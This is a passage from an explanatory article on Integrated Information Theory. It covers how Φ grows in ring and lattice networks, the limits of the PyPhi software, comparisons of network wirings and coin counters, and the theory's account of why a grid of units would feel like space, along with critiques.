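with N²/8 rounded down. For rings of 8, 10 and 11 units, the right-hand side is negative and the formula has nothing to add. At 13 units it gives 8.8 ibits, at 20 units more than 2.6 × 10^7, and at 40 units about 1.8 × 10^46. The true values are probably much higher, because the proof uses a very low minimum for φd.

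Each unit in the ring takes input from only three units, however large the ring gets, so Φ can grow very quickly without dense wiring. The theorem also implies, uncomfortably for IIT, that a physical device with 40 such simple units would have an enormous quantity of consciousness, unless an overlapping set of units or a different scale had a higher φs.

In a ring of N units, only arcs and the whole ring have distinctions. If a group of units has a gap, the units on either side have no effect that depends on both, so a cut between them loses nothing. A ring therefore has only N(N − 3) + 1 distinctions, which is 41 out of a possible 255 for eight units and 131 out of 8,191 for 13. With roughly N² distinctions, there can be at most about 2^(N²) relations. Mayeux had originally expected doubly exponential growth, which would require the number of distinctions sharing a unit to grow exponentially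 with N. Mayeux confirmed the count of distinctions by testing every mechanism in rings of 8, 10, 11 and 13 units, but unlike the two theorems, it has no proof for every N.

A computer can calculate Φ for one ring at a time, but those results would not show how Φ grows in larger rings. Two kinds of wiring can look almost the same at ten units and differ enormously at 40, because the overlaps that cause fast growth appear only in larger rings. A proof can cover every size at once by leaving the number of units, N, as a variable. Mayeux's proof has hundreds of cases, so Mayeux used Lean, a program that checks each step. Mayeux chose the ring and set the statements to prove, and language models wrote the formal proofs.

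### What the software can handle

Mayeux puts the limit for exact calculation with PyPhi at about a dozen units. The limit also depends on what a researcher wants to calculate, since finding φs for one chosen system takes far less computation than finding the complex and all its distinctions.

According to PyPhi's README, the standard release still calculates IIT 3.0, and IIT 4.0 requires the development version, which may contain bugs according to the documentation. IIT 3.0 and 4.0 define Φ differently, so two people could analyse the same network with different versions of PyPhi and get values that are not comparable.

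For larger systems, researchers can calculate only part of the structure. Mayner and colleagues did this with a model of 13 units, loosely based on the visual system, in which eight units respond to an input, four detect patterns among those eight, and one responds to any of the four detectors. Of the model's 8,191 possible mechanisms, they tested only the single units, every run of adjacent input units, every group of detectors, and groups of up to three directly connected units that spanned different levels. They limited the purviews to units directly connected to the mechanism and calculated relations among at most three distinctions.

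With every unit OFF, the sample contained 115 distinctions and 54,432 relations, with a Φ of 404.44 ibits. The Φ of the whole structure could be far higher. If 20 distinctions share a unit, they form 1,048,555 relations, not counting self-relations, but only 1,330 of these join two or three distinctions. The shortcut could add the missing relation strengths for the 115 known distinctions, but it could not recover distinctions that nobody looked for. The choice of mechanisms also favoured connection patterns that the researchers already thought were important for experiences of space and objects. The sample can therefore show that those patterns produce certain relations, but not how common such relations are in the full structure.

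Regular wiring allows exact shortcuts. In the family of systems where mechanisms determine their own next state, Zaeemzadeh and Tononi needed to test only K/2 + 1 partitions for a mechanism of K units. *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy* (2026) also relies on symmetry. It examines noisy networks with every unit ON, a state in which changing the wiring does not change the predictions for the next state. It derives its results from formulas and checks them with PyPhi. Such formulas are exact, but they apply only to the chosen wiring and often only to one state, whereas real neurons vary in their connections.

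PyPhi also lets researchers shrink a system by treating groups of units as single larger units, for example by reducing a hundred neurons to ten groups. But a scale chosen for convenience might not be the one with the highest φs, and the result would then be the Φ-structure of the wrong system. PyPhi can also quickly calculate upper limits on Φ, but the true value may be far lower, and because Φ is a sum, a limit on it doesn't show which distinctions exist.

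For a living brain, researchers usually use measures of activity that they expect to rise and fall with integrated information. One is the perturbational complexity index (PCI), which measures how varied the brain's electrical response to a magnetic pulse is. Mayner and colleagues propose another, based on how much activity patterns differ across a series of stimuli. They warn that this measure would be misleading for the retina or the cerebellum, where activity can vary a lot even though, according to IIT, the wiring cannot support consciousness.

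Barrett and colleagues object to calling such measures approximations of Φ. Physicists can work out how large the error is when they calculate a trajectory with Newton's theory of gravitation, but no one can do this for PCI, because the value of Φ isn't known for any brain. The evidence connecting PCI to Φ comes from small systems of logic gates and an earlier version of the theory. When researchers tried several other stand-ins for Φ on simple simulated systems, the same change often raised some and lowered others.

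## How do modular, looping, feedforward and lattice networks differ?

The same six units can have a Φ below 10 ibits or above 10,000, depending on how they connect. Albantakis and colleagues demonstrate this with five simulated networks. All five are in the state Abcdef, with A ON and the other units OFF, and every unit follows the same kind of rule. It adds up its inputs, counting ON as +1 and OFF as −1 and multiplying each by the weight of its connection. The total sets the probability that the unit turns ON:

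probability of ON = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × weighted total))

The weights into each unit add up to 1, and k, which controls the noise, is 4 in all five networks. So a unit turns ON 98.2 percent of the time when all its inputs are ON, and half the time when its inputs cancel out.

| Wiring | Complexes | Reported values |
|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | Ab, c, d, e, f | low Φ |
| Three modules | Ab, cd, ef | two or three distinctions and at most five relations each |
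| One-way loop | all six units | φs 1.74, Φ 7.65 |
| Specialised lattice | all six units | 27 distinctions, over 1.5 million relations, Φ 11,452 |
| Altered lattice | Abef, plus a second one among the other units | φs 0.27 for Abef, 0.15 for all six |

### Why the bottleneck and the modules break up

In the bottleneck network, five outer units all send output to A and take input from it. A simplified version without noise shows why this is a problem. Suppose the outer units copy A, and A turns ON when most of them are ON. In the state Abcdef, the outer units are OFF, so A must have been OFF a moment ago. A is now ON, so at least three outer units must have been ON. Sixteen past states fit these conditions, each with a probability of 1/16. They make up a quarter of the 64 possible states, so the cause information is 1/16 × log₂(1 / 0.25), or 0.125 ibits. If only one past state could have led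 to the present one, it would be 6 ibits.

The pair Ab has a higher φs than any larger set because a small set's power is spread over fewer past states. Each of the other four units is a complex on its own. A single unit can be a complex if it influences its own next state. It has no parts to separate, so all of its intrinsic information counts as integrated.

The modular network consists of three pairs of units, with strong connections within each pair and weak ones between pairs. A cut between the pairs removes very little, so each pair has a higher φs than the whole, and the network splits into three complexes. Each pair has only three possible mechanisms (each unit alone and the two together), which keeps its structure small.

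Marshall and colleagues measured the effect of such weak points in networks of four units, all OFF and somewhat noisier than those above. With evenly spread connections, φs was 0.339 ibits, or 48 percent of the intrinsic information. It was 0.148 ibits (21 percent) with two strongly connected pairs joined by weak links, and 0.063 ibits (10 percent) with three closely connected units and a fourth loosely attached.

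Another example is a cluster of five units whose strongest connections form a ring. As the cluster was built up, each added unit raised the intrinsic information, but φs stayed low up to four units because the units could always be divided without cutting the strong connections. The fifth unit closed the ring, and φs rose to 0.12. Adding any of three loosely attached units from outside the cluster lowered φs again.

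### A loop with only four relations

In the loop, each unit copies the one before it, and the first unit, A, copies the last, F. Removing any unit leaves a chain in which influence runs only one way, so every smaller set has a φs of zero and the whole loop is the complex.

The formula in *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy* explains the loop's φs of 1.74. The loss from a cut depends only on how many of the loop's links it severs, and at this noise level each severed link adds 0.873 ibits. Cuts are compared by dividing this loss by the number of possible connections severed. A cut through one link severs at most nine possible connections, so its quotient is at least 0.097. A cut that divides the loop into three neighbouring pairs severs two links and 20 possible connections, for a quotient of 0.087. This is the lowest quotient of any cut, so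 φs is the loss from this cut, 2 × 0.873 ibits, which matches the reported value apart from rounding.

In the loop, only single units specify distinctions. A and C together do not, for example, because A alone accounts for their effect on B and C alone for their effect on D. Each unit's cause is the unit before it and its effect is the unit after it, and each distinction has a φd of 0.956. Two distinctions can therefore overlap only where one unit's effect is also another's cause, as at D, which is the effect of C and the cause of E.

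There are six such places, but at two of them the states disagree. A is ON and specifies that B will be ON, while C is OFF and specifies that B was OFF. The same kind of mismatch occurs at F. That leaves four relations. Each covers one unit, and each distinction covers two, so φr is half of φd, or 0.478. The total is

Φ = 6 × 0.956 + 4 × 0.478 = 7.65 ibits

which is the published value. The relations connect B, D and F in a triangle and join C to E, while A's distinction has no relations at all. The loop is one complex, but its structure falls into three separate pieces.

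According to Albantakis and colleagues, adding units to the loop would not change its φs, but this is exactly true only if the links never make errors. At 98.2 percent reliability, the formula gives 1.35 ibits for a loop of 20 units. Φ would grow slowly because each new unit adds one distinction and at most one relation. Φ grows much faster in Mayeux's exclusive-or ring because each unit combines three inputs, so neighbouring units have joint effects.

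### What the lattice adds

The units of the specialised lattice have partly overlapping inputs and outputs, but each responds to a different combination of inputs. The overlap lets groups of units have effects that their members lack individually. The differences between units avoid a bottleneck, where many past states lead to the same present one.

In the lattice, all six units form the complex. Of the 63 groups of units in it, 27 have distinctions that agree with the state the whole system specifies, and Φ is about 1,500 times that of the loop. Nearly all of this Φ comes from relations, because there are so many of them. The average relation contributes less than 0.008 ibits, compared with 0.478 for a relation in the loop. The lattice still has only about one percent of the 134 million relations that 27 distinctions could form.

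Albantakis and colleagues then altered the lattice slightly. The six units as a whole still had a φs of 0.15 ibits, but the four units Abef had 0.27 ibits and so became the complex. The other two units became background conditions for it and also formed a second complex with a low φs. An observer watching the network's behaviour would still find a well-integrated system of six units, but the theory's exclusion rule leaves two of them out of the main experience because the φs of the other four is 0.12 ibits higher than that of all six.

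### How the results depend on noise

In *Intrinsic Cause–Effect Power*, Mayner, Marshall and Tononi (2026) varied k in the original lattice. All six units still formed a single complex when k was above about 0.775, the value at which a unit with all its inputs ON turns ON 68 percent of the time. Below that value, where the units are noisier, the lattice split into complexes of two units. The single large complex therefore does not depend on fine-tuning the noise.

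The same paper revised the definition of φs. The authors argue that a system can make a difference to itself only if it has alternatives, and a system certain to enter one particular state has none. They call having alternatives *intrinsic differentiation* and measure it as −log₂ p, where p is the probability of the state the system specifies. φs can now never exceed this value, which is zero when p is 1.

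The new limit lowers the lattice's φs when k is above about 2.84, so it applies at the original value of 4. It affects the loop far more, lowering its φs from 1.74 to 0.16 ibits, because the loop enters its specified state with a probability of 0.897 and −log₂ 0.897 is about 0.16. The loop is still a complex, because its parts have a φs of zero under either definition. Any system without noise now has a φs of zero, including all of Mayeux's rings, whose units never make errors.

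In the 2023 version of the theory, perfect reliability helped a system reach a high φs. In the 2026 version, a loop of any length reaches its highest φs with some noise, and *System-level nonequivalence* proves that this value is always below 1 ibit. A loop of ten units, for example, reaches its maximum of 0.94 ibits when each link is 93.7 percent reliable.

### Why a silent unit differs from a disabled one

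A second study by Albantakis and colleagues keeps the wiring fixed and changes one unit. The network has five units with excitatory and inhibitory connections, and they compared three versions of it:

| Unit E | Complex | Distinctions | Φ (ibits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ON | ABcdE | 23 | 22.26 |
| OFF | ABcde | 23 | somewhat lower |
| Locked OFF | ABcd | 14 | 3.35 |

With E ON, the 23 distinctions had 13,740 relations. Turning E OFF barely changed φs and left the number of distinctions the same, but it changed the causes or effects of several distinctions and reduced the number of relations. The third version had the same activity as the second, with A and B ON and the rest OFF, and differed only in that E could no longer turn ON.

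This matters because of how intrinsic information is calculated. Suppose that B copies E with 90 percent reliability and that E is OFF. If E could also have been ON, its effect on B is 0.763 ibits, the same as in the copying pair. If E can only be OFF, B's chance of being OFF next is 90 percent both given E's current state and averaged over E's possible states, so E has no effect on B. No other unit can affect E either, because nothing changes its state. Every distinction that includes E in its mechanism, cause or effect therefore has to disappear or change.

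Φ drops partly because the system is smaller. Five units have 31 possible distinctions and four have 15, so the smaller complex has a larger share of its possible distinctions. Albantakis and colleagues also expect a single unit to matter less in a large system.

They conclude from the comparison that a brain region whose neurons are all silent but in working order could support a rich experience, such as empty space or a feeling of "pure presence". This follows from how the theory defines cause and effect. The simulation shows what that definition implies for five units, but finding out whether disabling a silent neuron changes what someone feels would take experiments on people.

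### Three ways to count coins

The third study compares systems that do the same job, which is to count coins like a tollbooth that opens after eight. Each system has three units without noise. Each coin moves the system to the next of its eight states, and without a coin it stays in its current state. After the eighth coin, the output turns ON and the count starts again.

The systems differ in which pattern of units represents each number, and this determines their wiring. An ordinary binary counter runs through 000, 100, 010, 110, 001, 101, 011 and 111. A changes with every coin regardless of B and C, so neither of them influences A. B changes only if A is ON, and C changes only if A and B are both ON.

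The same count could use the states 000, 100, 010, 101, 110, 111, 011 and 001, in that order. In this version, B copies A, C copies B, and the next state of A depends on all three units, so the units influence one another in a loop. Someone who saw only the coins and the gate could not tell the two counters apart.

Albantakis and colleagues analysed their three counters after the first coin, in the state 100. The first was a complex with a φs of 2 ibits, six of the seven possible distinctions and a Φ of 21.01. The second had the same φs but fewer distinctions and relations, and its Φ was 3.64. In the third, A influenced B and C, but neither influenced A. Its φs was zero, and it split into three small complexes.

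On this account, the three counters would differ in experience although they do the same thing and pass through equivalent sequences of states. The first two are equally irreducible as wholes, and their difference in Φ comes entirely from what the subsets of units do within each system.

These figures use the 2023 definition. The revised formula would give all three counters a φs of zero because they have no noise. With a little noise, the first two would have a φs above zero, but the third would still have zero because one-way wiring gives zero at any noise level.

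Albantakis and Tononi (2019) had already shown in *Causal Composition* that such differences are common. They examined all 40,320 noiseless systems of three binary units in which every state has exactly one predecessor. Some of these systems cycle through all eight states. An observer can perfectly predict the next state of any of these systems from its present one. Yet the systems varied in how much information their subsets of units had about one another and in how integrated they were, with some not integrated at all.

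Albantakis and Tononi also compared each system with one that runs through the same states in reverse. More than half of these pairs differed in the information of their subsets, in their integration, or in both. The study used a simplified measure from before IIT 4.0, so its values cannot be compared with the Φ of the coin counters. However, it covers every system of its kind instead of three chosen examples.

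Watching a system run may not reveal how its units are connected, even if all of them are visible. *Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems*, published in 2008, describes four elements that count in binary from 0 to 15. In one version, the elements influence one another, and the measure of integration then used was 4 or 0.19 bits, depending on the state. In the other, they are unconnected, and each repeats its own pattern using a memory of up to eight steps. Both versions produce the same sequence, but the second has no integration in any state. Only an experimenter who set the elements' states could tell the two apart.

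### Why a feedforward network has no structure as a whole

The third coin counter illustrates a general rule about feedforward networks, whose units can be ordered so that influence runs only from earlier ones to later ones. Cutting the first unit's inputs from the rest changes nothing, as with two units where only one influences the other, so φs is zero however large the network is or however complicated its behaviour.

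More generally, φs is zero unless every unit can influence every other, directly or through a chain of units. If one unit cannot reach another, some cut loses nothing, so the network as a whole cannot be a complex. Only complexes have Φ-structures. Units that influence themselves can still be complexes on their own, as in the third counter, and so can any loops inside the network.

A return connection makes the whole network irreducible, but sometimes only slightly. If two units, A and B, copy each other with 90 percent reliability, φs is 1.374 ibits under the 2023 definition. If B still copies A with 90 percent reliability but A copies B with only 51 percent, φs is about 0.013 ibits. As the return connection weakens, φs falls smoothly to zero.

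Feedforward networks matter to the theory because they can match the behaviour of any system with discrete states and feedback. Albantakis and colleagues conclude that an unconscious system could do everything a conscious one does, while critics use the same fact to argue that the theory is untestable. Real computers are rarely pure feedforward systems, but their wiring could also keep their Φ low. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) describes a network of four units with a Φ of 391.25 ibits, and a computer of 117 units that simulates it exactly but has a Φ below 6 ibits.

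### From six units to the brain

Albantakis and colleagues relate most of the networks to parts of the brain. They compare the modular network to the cerebellum, which has several times more neurons than the cerebral cortex but does not seem to contribute to consciousness. As evidence, they cite people who live without a cerebellum. They compare the copy loop to pathways that run from the cortex through the basal ganglia and thalamus and back, and the lattice to the back of the cortex. Weak points can also appear without any change in wiring. In early slow-wave sleep, neurons in the cortex can no longer respond to one another steadily, which could break one large complex into many small ones.

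Some of these comparisons rest on rules that hold for networks of any size. A one-way pathway cannot be a complex, and a loop of units that only copy one another has no distinctions beyond those of its single units. But neurons in the basal ganglia combine many inputs, so the copy loop's low Φ is weak evidence about them. Albantakis and colleagues have a better argument for leaving the basal ganglia pathways out of the main complex, which is that a cut across a long loop makes far less difference than a cut across a large lattice.

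The comparison with the cerebellum has a similar gap. Weak links between modules would explain why the cerebellum is not one large complex, but not why each module has little or no experience of its own. The simulated modules have a low Φ because they consist of two units, whereas a cerebellar module contains a great many neurons. Mayeux's ring shows that a few dozen simple units can have an enormous Φ under the 2023 definition. Ruling out rich experience in a cerebellar module under IIT would require an analysis of the wiring inside it.

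The simulations support the claim about the cortex even less directly. Albantakis and colleagues describe their networks as illustrations. They chose the weights by hand, analysed each network in a single state, and do not report how often other lattices of six units form one complex. The altered lattice shows that a small change can prevent a lattice from forming one. The simulations make it plausible that a dense lattice of specialised neurons could be a large complex, but they cannot show that the back of the cortex is one, or that its φs is higher than that of the areas around it.

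In 2023, Albantakis and colleagues counted the seemingly near-deterministic interactions between cortical neurons in the cortex's favour, but under the 2026 definition such reliability limits φs. Mayner and colleagues respond that the relevant units may be groups of neurons instead of single cells. Many different patterns of activity can count as the same state of a group, so the group's next state is less predictable than that of any one neuron. In one of their examples, two noisy units had a higher φs when treated as a single larger unit, but only within a certain range of noise. The cortex's φs therefore depends on how large its units are and how reliably they interact at that scale.

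## Why would a grid feel like space?

Two Φ-structures can have the same Φ and still be different experiences. In IIT, explaining why an experience feels the way it does therefore requires showing that its Φ-structure has the right shape. IIT researchers first tried this with space. In *Why Does Space Feel the Way it Does?*, Haun and Tononi chose it because people can distinguish some of its parts by paying attention. The blue of the sky seems to have no parts, but anyone can pick out one patch of the sky, then half of that patch, then a larger patch around both.

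Grasso, Hendren and Tononi (2026) argue in *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure* that space is a quality in its own right and needs an explanation as much as colour or pain does. Without space, they suggest, colours would all lie on top of one another, more like smells. People tend instead to treat space as a neutral background for colours and shapes.

### Spots and how they overlap

Haun and Tononi start with the night sky. They use the word *spot* for any part of it that a person can pick out, from a single star to the whole visible sky. A spot can be empty. When a star appears, it appears somewhere, so they reason that a dark spot of the same size and position was already part of the experience. The felt space of the body has spots too, with touch and pressure in place of colour.

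They argue that the sky feels extended because of the way its spots overlap:

- **Reflexivity:** every spot overlaps itself.
- **Inclusion:** a spot contains smaller spots and lies inside larger ones.
- **Connection:** a spot partly overlaps other spots, and the part they share is also a spot.
- **Fusion:** two spots that partly overlap make up a larger spot, which contains both and nothing else.

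*Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure* explains what would go wrong without inclusion, connection or fusion. A spot that contained no others would feel like a point, and a spot inside no other would feel like the whole field. Without connection, neighbouring spots would have no definite distance between them. Without fusion, space would feel broken into pieces.

In the theory, reflexivity helps distinguish felt space from felt time. A spot "points to" itself, meaning it stays where it is, whereas a moment in felt time points away from itself towards other moments.

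*Consciousness and the fallacy of misplaced objectivity* (Ellia, Hendren and colleagues, 2021) presents these properties as true of every conceivable spatial experience. Even within the theory, there are two exceptions, because the whole field has nothing around it and the smallest points have nothing inside them.

### A line of eight units

Haun and Tononi needed a physical system whose distinctions overlap in the same way. They simulated a line of eight binary units, A to H, in which each unit takes input from itself and its immediate neighbours. An ON unit sends 1 to itself and 0.25 to each neighbour. If x is the total input, then

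probability of ON = x^5 / (0.25 + x^5)

An OFF unit always stays OFF if it has no input. It has a 0.4 percent chance of turning ON if one neighbour is ON, and an 11 percent chance if both are. An ON unit stays ON 80 percent of the time without input from its neighbours. The links between neighbours are therefore weak, but they are important to the model.

The pair CD, with both units OFF, shows why. With B's state random, C has a 99.8 percent chance of staying OFF. If noise also replaces the signal from D, the chance falls to 97.0 percent, and the formula for integrated information gives a loss of just under 0.041. D loses the same amount when noise replaces the signal from C, so the pair's effect has a value of 0.081. Without the two links between C and D, each unit would affect only itself and the pair would have no distinction.

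With all eight units OFF, 133 of the 255 possible groups had distinctions. This count fits the rule that a group has a distinction if no gap inside it is wider than one unit. C and E qualify together because both exchange signals with D, but C and F do not qualify because two units separate them. The rule gives 133 groups for a line of eight units and 79 for a line of seven, and a later simulation also found 79.

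Barrett and colleagues explain the principle with a simpler rule, under which only unbroken runs of units have distinctions, because a group with a gap can be split there without cutting any direct link. The rule conveys the idea, but a line of eight units has only 36 unbroken runs, so most of the distinctions in the simulation belong to groups with gaps.

If the wider rule also holds for longer lines, each added unit multiplies the number of distinctions by about 1.6. The number of relations in a line grid could then grow doubly exponentially, unlike in Mayeux's ring.

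### From spots to distinctions

The distinction of the group CDE has both its cause and its effect over C, D and E, which is how the grid matches reflexivity. In 115 of the 133 distinctions, the cause and effect are over identical units. In 16 they differ by one unit, and in two they differ by two.

The distinction CDE includes the distinction DE and lies inside CDEF. CDE and DEF are connected because the units they share, D and E, have a distinction of their own. The two also fuse into CDEF, because their combined units, C, D, E and F, have a distinction too.

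The same holds in the other direction. CDE is both the part shared by BCDE and CDEF and the fusion of CD and DE.

The groups without distinctions also matter. Haun and Tononi require that anything overlapping both CDE and DEF should also overlap DE. A distinction over C and F alone would break this requirement, but C and F are too far apart to have one.

| Property | Definition | Example in the grid |
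|---|---|---|
| Region | the spots that a spot includes | CDE covers CD and DE |
| Location | the spots that include it | CDE lies in CDEFG, which lies in ABCDEFGH |
| Size | how many spots it includes | CDEF is larger than CDE |
| Boundary | the smallest spots connected to it | CDEF has BC on one side and FG on the other |
| Distance | the smallest spot that contains two others | BC and FG are as far apart as BCDEFG is long |

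Location works like a postal address, which places a house in a street, a town and a country. The definition of a boundary also works at the ends of the line. ABCD has only one boundary, DE, because the line ends at A. The whole line has no boundary, just as people do not see a border around their visual field with more space beyond it.

A simpler theory might define distance as the number of links between two units, so that A is one step from B and two from C. Grasso and colleagues object that someone outside the network would have to count the steps. In IIT, each distance corresponds to a distinction, and all these distinctions exist at once. The contrast is less clear than they suggest, since someone also has to compare several distinctions to find the smallest one containing both A and C. Defenders of IIT would have to reply that the pattern of relations already settles which distinction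 is smallest, whether or not anyone makes the comparison.

### How well the grid fits

Haun and Tononi counted 7,976 relations between two distinctions, out of 8,778 possible pairs. They also counted more than 870,000 relations among three distinctions. This exceeds the 383,306 possible groups of three because, under the 2019 definition, the same group could have several relations.

Their text says that 118 distinctions satisfy connection. It prints the number that are extended, meaning that they satisfy connection, fusion and inclusion, as "117/13", with a digit missing. A breakdown elsewhere in the paper resolves this:

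| Distinctions in the grid | Number |
|---|---|
| Extended both upwards, to larger distinctions, and downwards, to smaller ones | 81 |
| Extended in only one direction | 36 |
| Not connected to others | 16 |
| Total | 133 |

There are therefore 81 fully extended distinctions, and adding those extended in one direction brings the total to 117. The breakdown also leaves 117 connected distinctions, one fewer than the number in the text. The 16 unconnected distinctions each cover a single unit, so they serve as points.

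As a control, Haun and Tononi used a network with the same number of units and connections as the grid but with scrambled wiring. It had 153 distinctions, 20 more than the grid, but none of them were extended. Only one satisfied connection both upwards and downwards, and 18 did not even overlap themselves. Having many distinctions is therefore not enough to produce the pattern.

However, the control is fairly weak, because the scrambling also turned some connections negative, so the two networks differ in more than their layout. Haun and Tononi mention similar results for other random networks but do not report them. They also leave open which other regular kinds of wiring would produce an extended structure. The comparison shows that a grid can have the pattern and a random network can lack it, but other networks might have it too.

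On this account, if the structure lacked only its largest distinction, a person might still experience small stretches of space, but not as parts of a single larger one. Without the smallest distinctions, space would remain but with less detail.

### Stars and attention

An account of empty space also has to allow for things appearing in it. Haun and Tononi switched on units C to F, as a bright patch in the visual field might do. Every group of units that had a distinction kept it. Relations involving CDEF and the distinctions inside it generally became stronger, while those with the larger distinctions around it became weaker. Haun and Tononi interpret this as the region standing out more while its location stands out less.

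In this state, 75 of the 133 distinctions were extended in at least one direction, down from 117. Haun and Tononi still call the structure generally extended. But a star does not seem to make the sky around it feel less spread out. They also do not explain how many distinctions could stop being extended before an experience was no longer spatial. They note that the result depends on how active units affect one another. If connections between active units grew stronger, most of the relations might too.

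They modelled attention as an increase in how readily units respond. With every unit OFF, they lowered the constant in the formula from 0.25 to 0.225 for units C to F. This strengthened many relations around CDEF and left 112 distinctions extended in at least one direction. No unit changed its state, so in this model attention can change an experience without changing activity.

The change affected CDEF and 11 smaller distinctions inside it, including CDE, DE and the single units. Haun and Tononi argue that such bundles overlap in the same way as the distinctions in them, but they acknowledge that they are inferring the match for each single distinction.

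### Adding a second dimension

The visual field has at least two dimensions, so Haun and Tononi also looked at a flat grid in which each unit connects to itself and to six neighbours in a hexagon around it. They analysed a sample of distinctions in a small corner of this grid. Neighbouring patches had distinctions, and these overlapped as they did in the line.

A definition adapted from topology, the study of which features of a shape stay the same when it is stretched, distinguishes a line from a surface. If overlapping pieces cover a line, they can always be trimmed until no point lies in more than two of them. On a flat surface, some points may still have to lie in three. The dimension is one less than the largest number of pieces that may have to share a point, so a line is one-dimensional and a surface is two-dimensional.

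Applied strictly, the definition gives the simulated line two dimensions instead of one, because groups with gaps, such as BD, add extra overlaps. Haun and Tononi compare its shape to a long, flat ribbon. They expect the hexagonal grid to have three dimensions, like a sheet with some thickness. A line of units therefore matches a one-dimensional space cleanly only in an idealised grid.

### A map that does the same job

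The brain contains many maps of the visual field, in which neighbouring neurons respond to neighbouring places. IIT implies that such a map produces the feeling of space only if its units also affect one another. In *Of maps and grids*, Grasso, Haun and Tononi (2021) tested what difference these interactions make in a simulated eye that turns towards a bright dot.

The eye had seven light receptors, and each sent its signal to one unit in a middle layer. The seven middle units controlled four muscles. If the active units lay to one side of the centre, the muscles pulled unevenly and the eye turned until the dot fell on the central receptor. In the grid version, the middle units had weak links to their neighbours, while in the map version each was linked only to itself.

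Over 2,000 simulated trials, the two versions behaved almost identically. Both typically centred the dot within 50 time steps, and both could follow a moving dot if it was slow enough. The relation between receptor input and muscle response was also very similar in the two versions, with a correlation of 0.97. An observer could work out the dot's position from the activity of either middle layer.

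The grid had one cause-effect structure with 79 distinctions, which overlapped the way spots in space do. The map split into seven separate units, each with one distinction over itself. According to the theory, the map could not experience space, although it contained the same information as the grid about where the dot was.

Grasso and colleagues draw a prediction from this. Suppose someone scrambled the connections from the receptors to the grid, then scrambled the connections to the muscles to cancel the change. The eye would still follow a dot moving steadily from right to left, but according to IIT, the dot would seem to jump between random places. Nobody could detect this difference by watching the eye, because its movements would be almost the same as before.

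Like the coin counters, the two versions do the same task but have very different cause-effect structures. The comparison cannot show that one of them experiences space, because that conclusion depends on accepting IIT. Grasso and colleagues cite the effects of brain damage as support. Damage to one side of the visual cortex, which resembles a stack of grids, can remove half of the visual field. Patients often do not notice a dark area, because that part of space is absent for them, and it can be missing from what they imagine as well. By contrast, damage to the pretectal nuclei, small structures below the cortex that act more like maps, disturbs eye movements but affects visual experience only indirectly.

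These cases fit the distinction between grids and maps, but the cortex and the pretectal nuclei also differ in size, connections and much else. Haun and Tononi mention a harder case, the superior colliculus, which helps to control eye movements. It also has a grid-like organisation but lies outside the cortex. If it contributes nothing to the experience of space, proponents of IIT have to show that it lies outside the main complex.

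The most direct evidence would come from changing the links between neighbouring neurons without changing their activity. A few experiments on warped visual space have tried to approximate this.

### What later work adds

Haun and Tononi used the 2019 definitions, which did not include the congruence test. They left out Φ because they were interested in the quality of the experience, not its quantity. Barrett and colleagues, who call the account a notable achievement, point out that this avoids one of the theory's main problems. In such simple grids, the wiring alone shows which groups have distinctions, so nobody has to calculate Φ.

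The 2019 study also did not test whether the grid was a complex and could therefore have an experience of its own. *Of maps and grids* reports that the seven-unit grid holds together as a single entity. In later work, *Why does time feel the way it does?* applies IIT 4.0 to grids with one-way connections and assumes that the grid belongs to a larger complex, while *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure* describes felt space as a Φ-fold within a larger Φ-structure. This is more realistic for a brain, but the explanation then depends on the larger complex, which nobody has analysed.

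The 2026 definition of φs creates a problem for the original model because it gives zero to any system that is certain to enter one particular state. When all eight units are OFF, none receives any input, so all are certain to stay OFF. Neither the isolated grid nor any part of it would be a complex in this state, even though it was meant to resemble an empty sky. A little spontaneous firing would remove the certainty, and noisy input from the rest of a larger complex could too. Someone would have to repeat the analysis with such noise to find out whether the pattern of distinctions survives.

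*Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure* restates the account in IIT 4.0 terms and gives reflexivity a larger role. Each relation between spots must now hold in the same way for causes and effects. This requirement distinguishes spatial inclusion, connection and fusion from the directed versions that the theory uses for time.

*The unfathomable richness of seeing* (Haun and Tononi, 2025) applies the account to a debate about how much people see. Many researchers think visual experience is sparse and consists mainly of summaries, such as "a street with some trees". Haun and Tononi distinguish three levels: recognised objects and scenes, groupings of features, and the field of spots underneath. They argue that nobody can see an object without seeing the groupings that make it up, or a grouping without the spatial field it lies in. Seeing even a blank wall would then involve a vast number of spots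 and relations.

It follows that people see far more than they can use, report or remember. This would explain why reports seem to leave out so much of experience, but it also makes the claim harder to check, because most of the proposed detail could never appear in a report.

### Does a pattern of overlaps feel like anything?

Gangloff (2022), in *On the constitution of the concept of space*, doubts that spots and overlaps capture what space feels like. The description resembles the mathematical definition of a topology, which is a choice of which groups of things in a collection count as regions, such that the overlap of two regions and the union of any number of them are also regions. Any collection can have a topology. The items on a shopping list have one if every possible group of items counts as a region, yet a shopping list does not feel like a space. In Gangloff's view, such a description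 captures how people locate objects in space but not the feeling of space itself.

IIT has a good answer to the part about shopping lists. Every group counts equally in that topology, but a group in the grid counts only if it has an irreducible cause and effect, and 122 of the 255 groups do not. C and F, for example, would form a region on the list but form no distinction in the grid. The scrambled network also shows that the grid's pattern can't be assigned to an arbitrary set of units. Haun and Tononi themselves contrast the parts of a space in topology, which are abstract, with those in IIT, which have to exist as causes and effects within the system.

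This answer shows that the pattern is special, but not that it feels like space. Temperature ranges also include one another, overlap and join into larger ranges, yet a temperature scale does not feel like space. A proponent of IIT could reply that nobody feels the whole scale at once, whereas someone looking at the sky experiences all the spots in it together.

Felt time is a harder case, because a single moment of experience can contain many overlapping stretches of time. These stretches also show inclusion, connection and fusion, so the theory has to rely on reflexivity to tell space from time. That distinction then depends on the claim that spots "point to" themselves, which is the property least obvious in introspection. The broader question of whether any structure could be the same thing as a feeling applies to all of IIT's accounts.

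Gangloff also questions the starting point, suggesting that someone who looks at a white screen and finds spots on it may be applying a way of looking that they learned from seeing objects and have forgotten learning. Gangloff proposes starting with movement instead. On this view, space is what allows a person to move, and an object's depth depends on how far out of reach it is. People learn how large an object looks when they can touch it, and they judge its distance by comparing that with how large it looks now.

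Gangloff supports this with an experience on an aeroplane. What looked like large grey bubbles far out in the sky turned out to be drops of water on the window. Their apparent size and distance changed after a small movement of the head. Someone lying on their back under a plain blue sky has no such clues and cannot tell how far away anything is.

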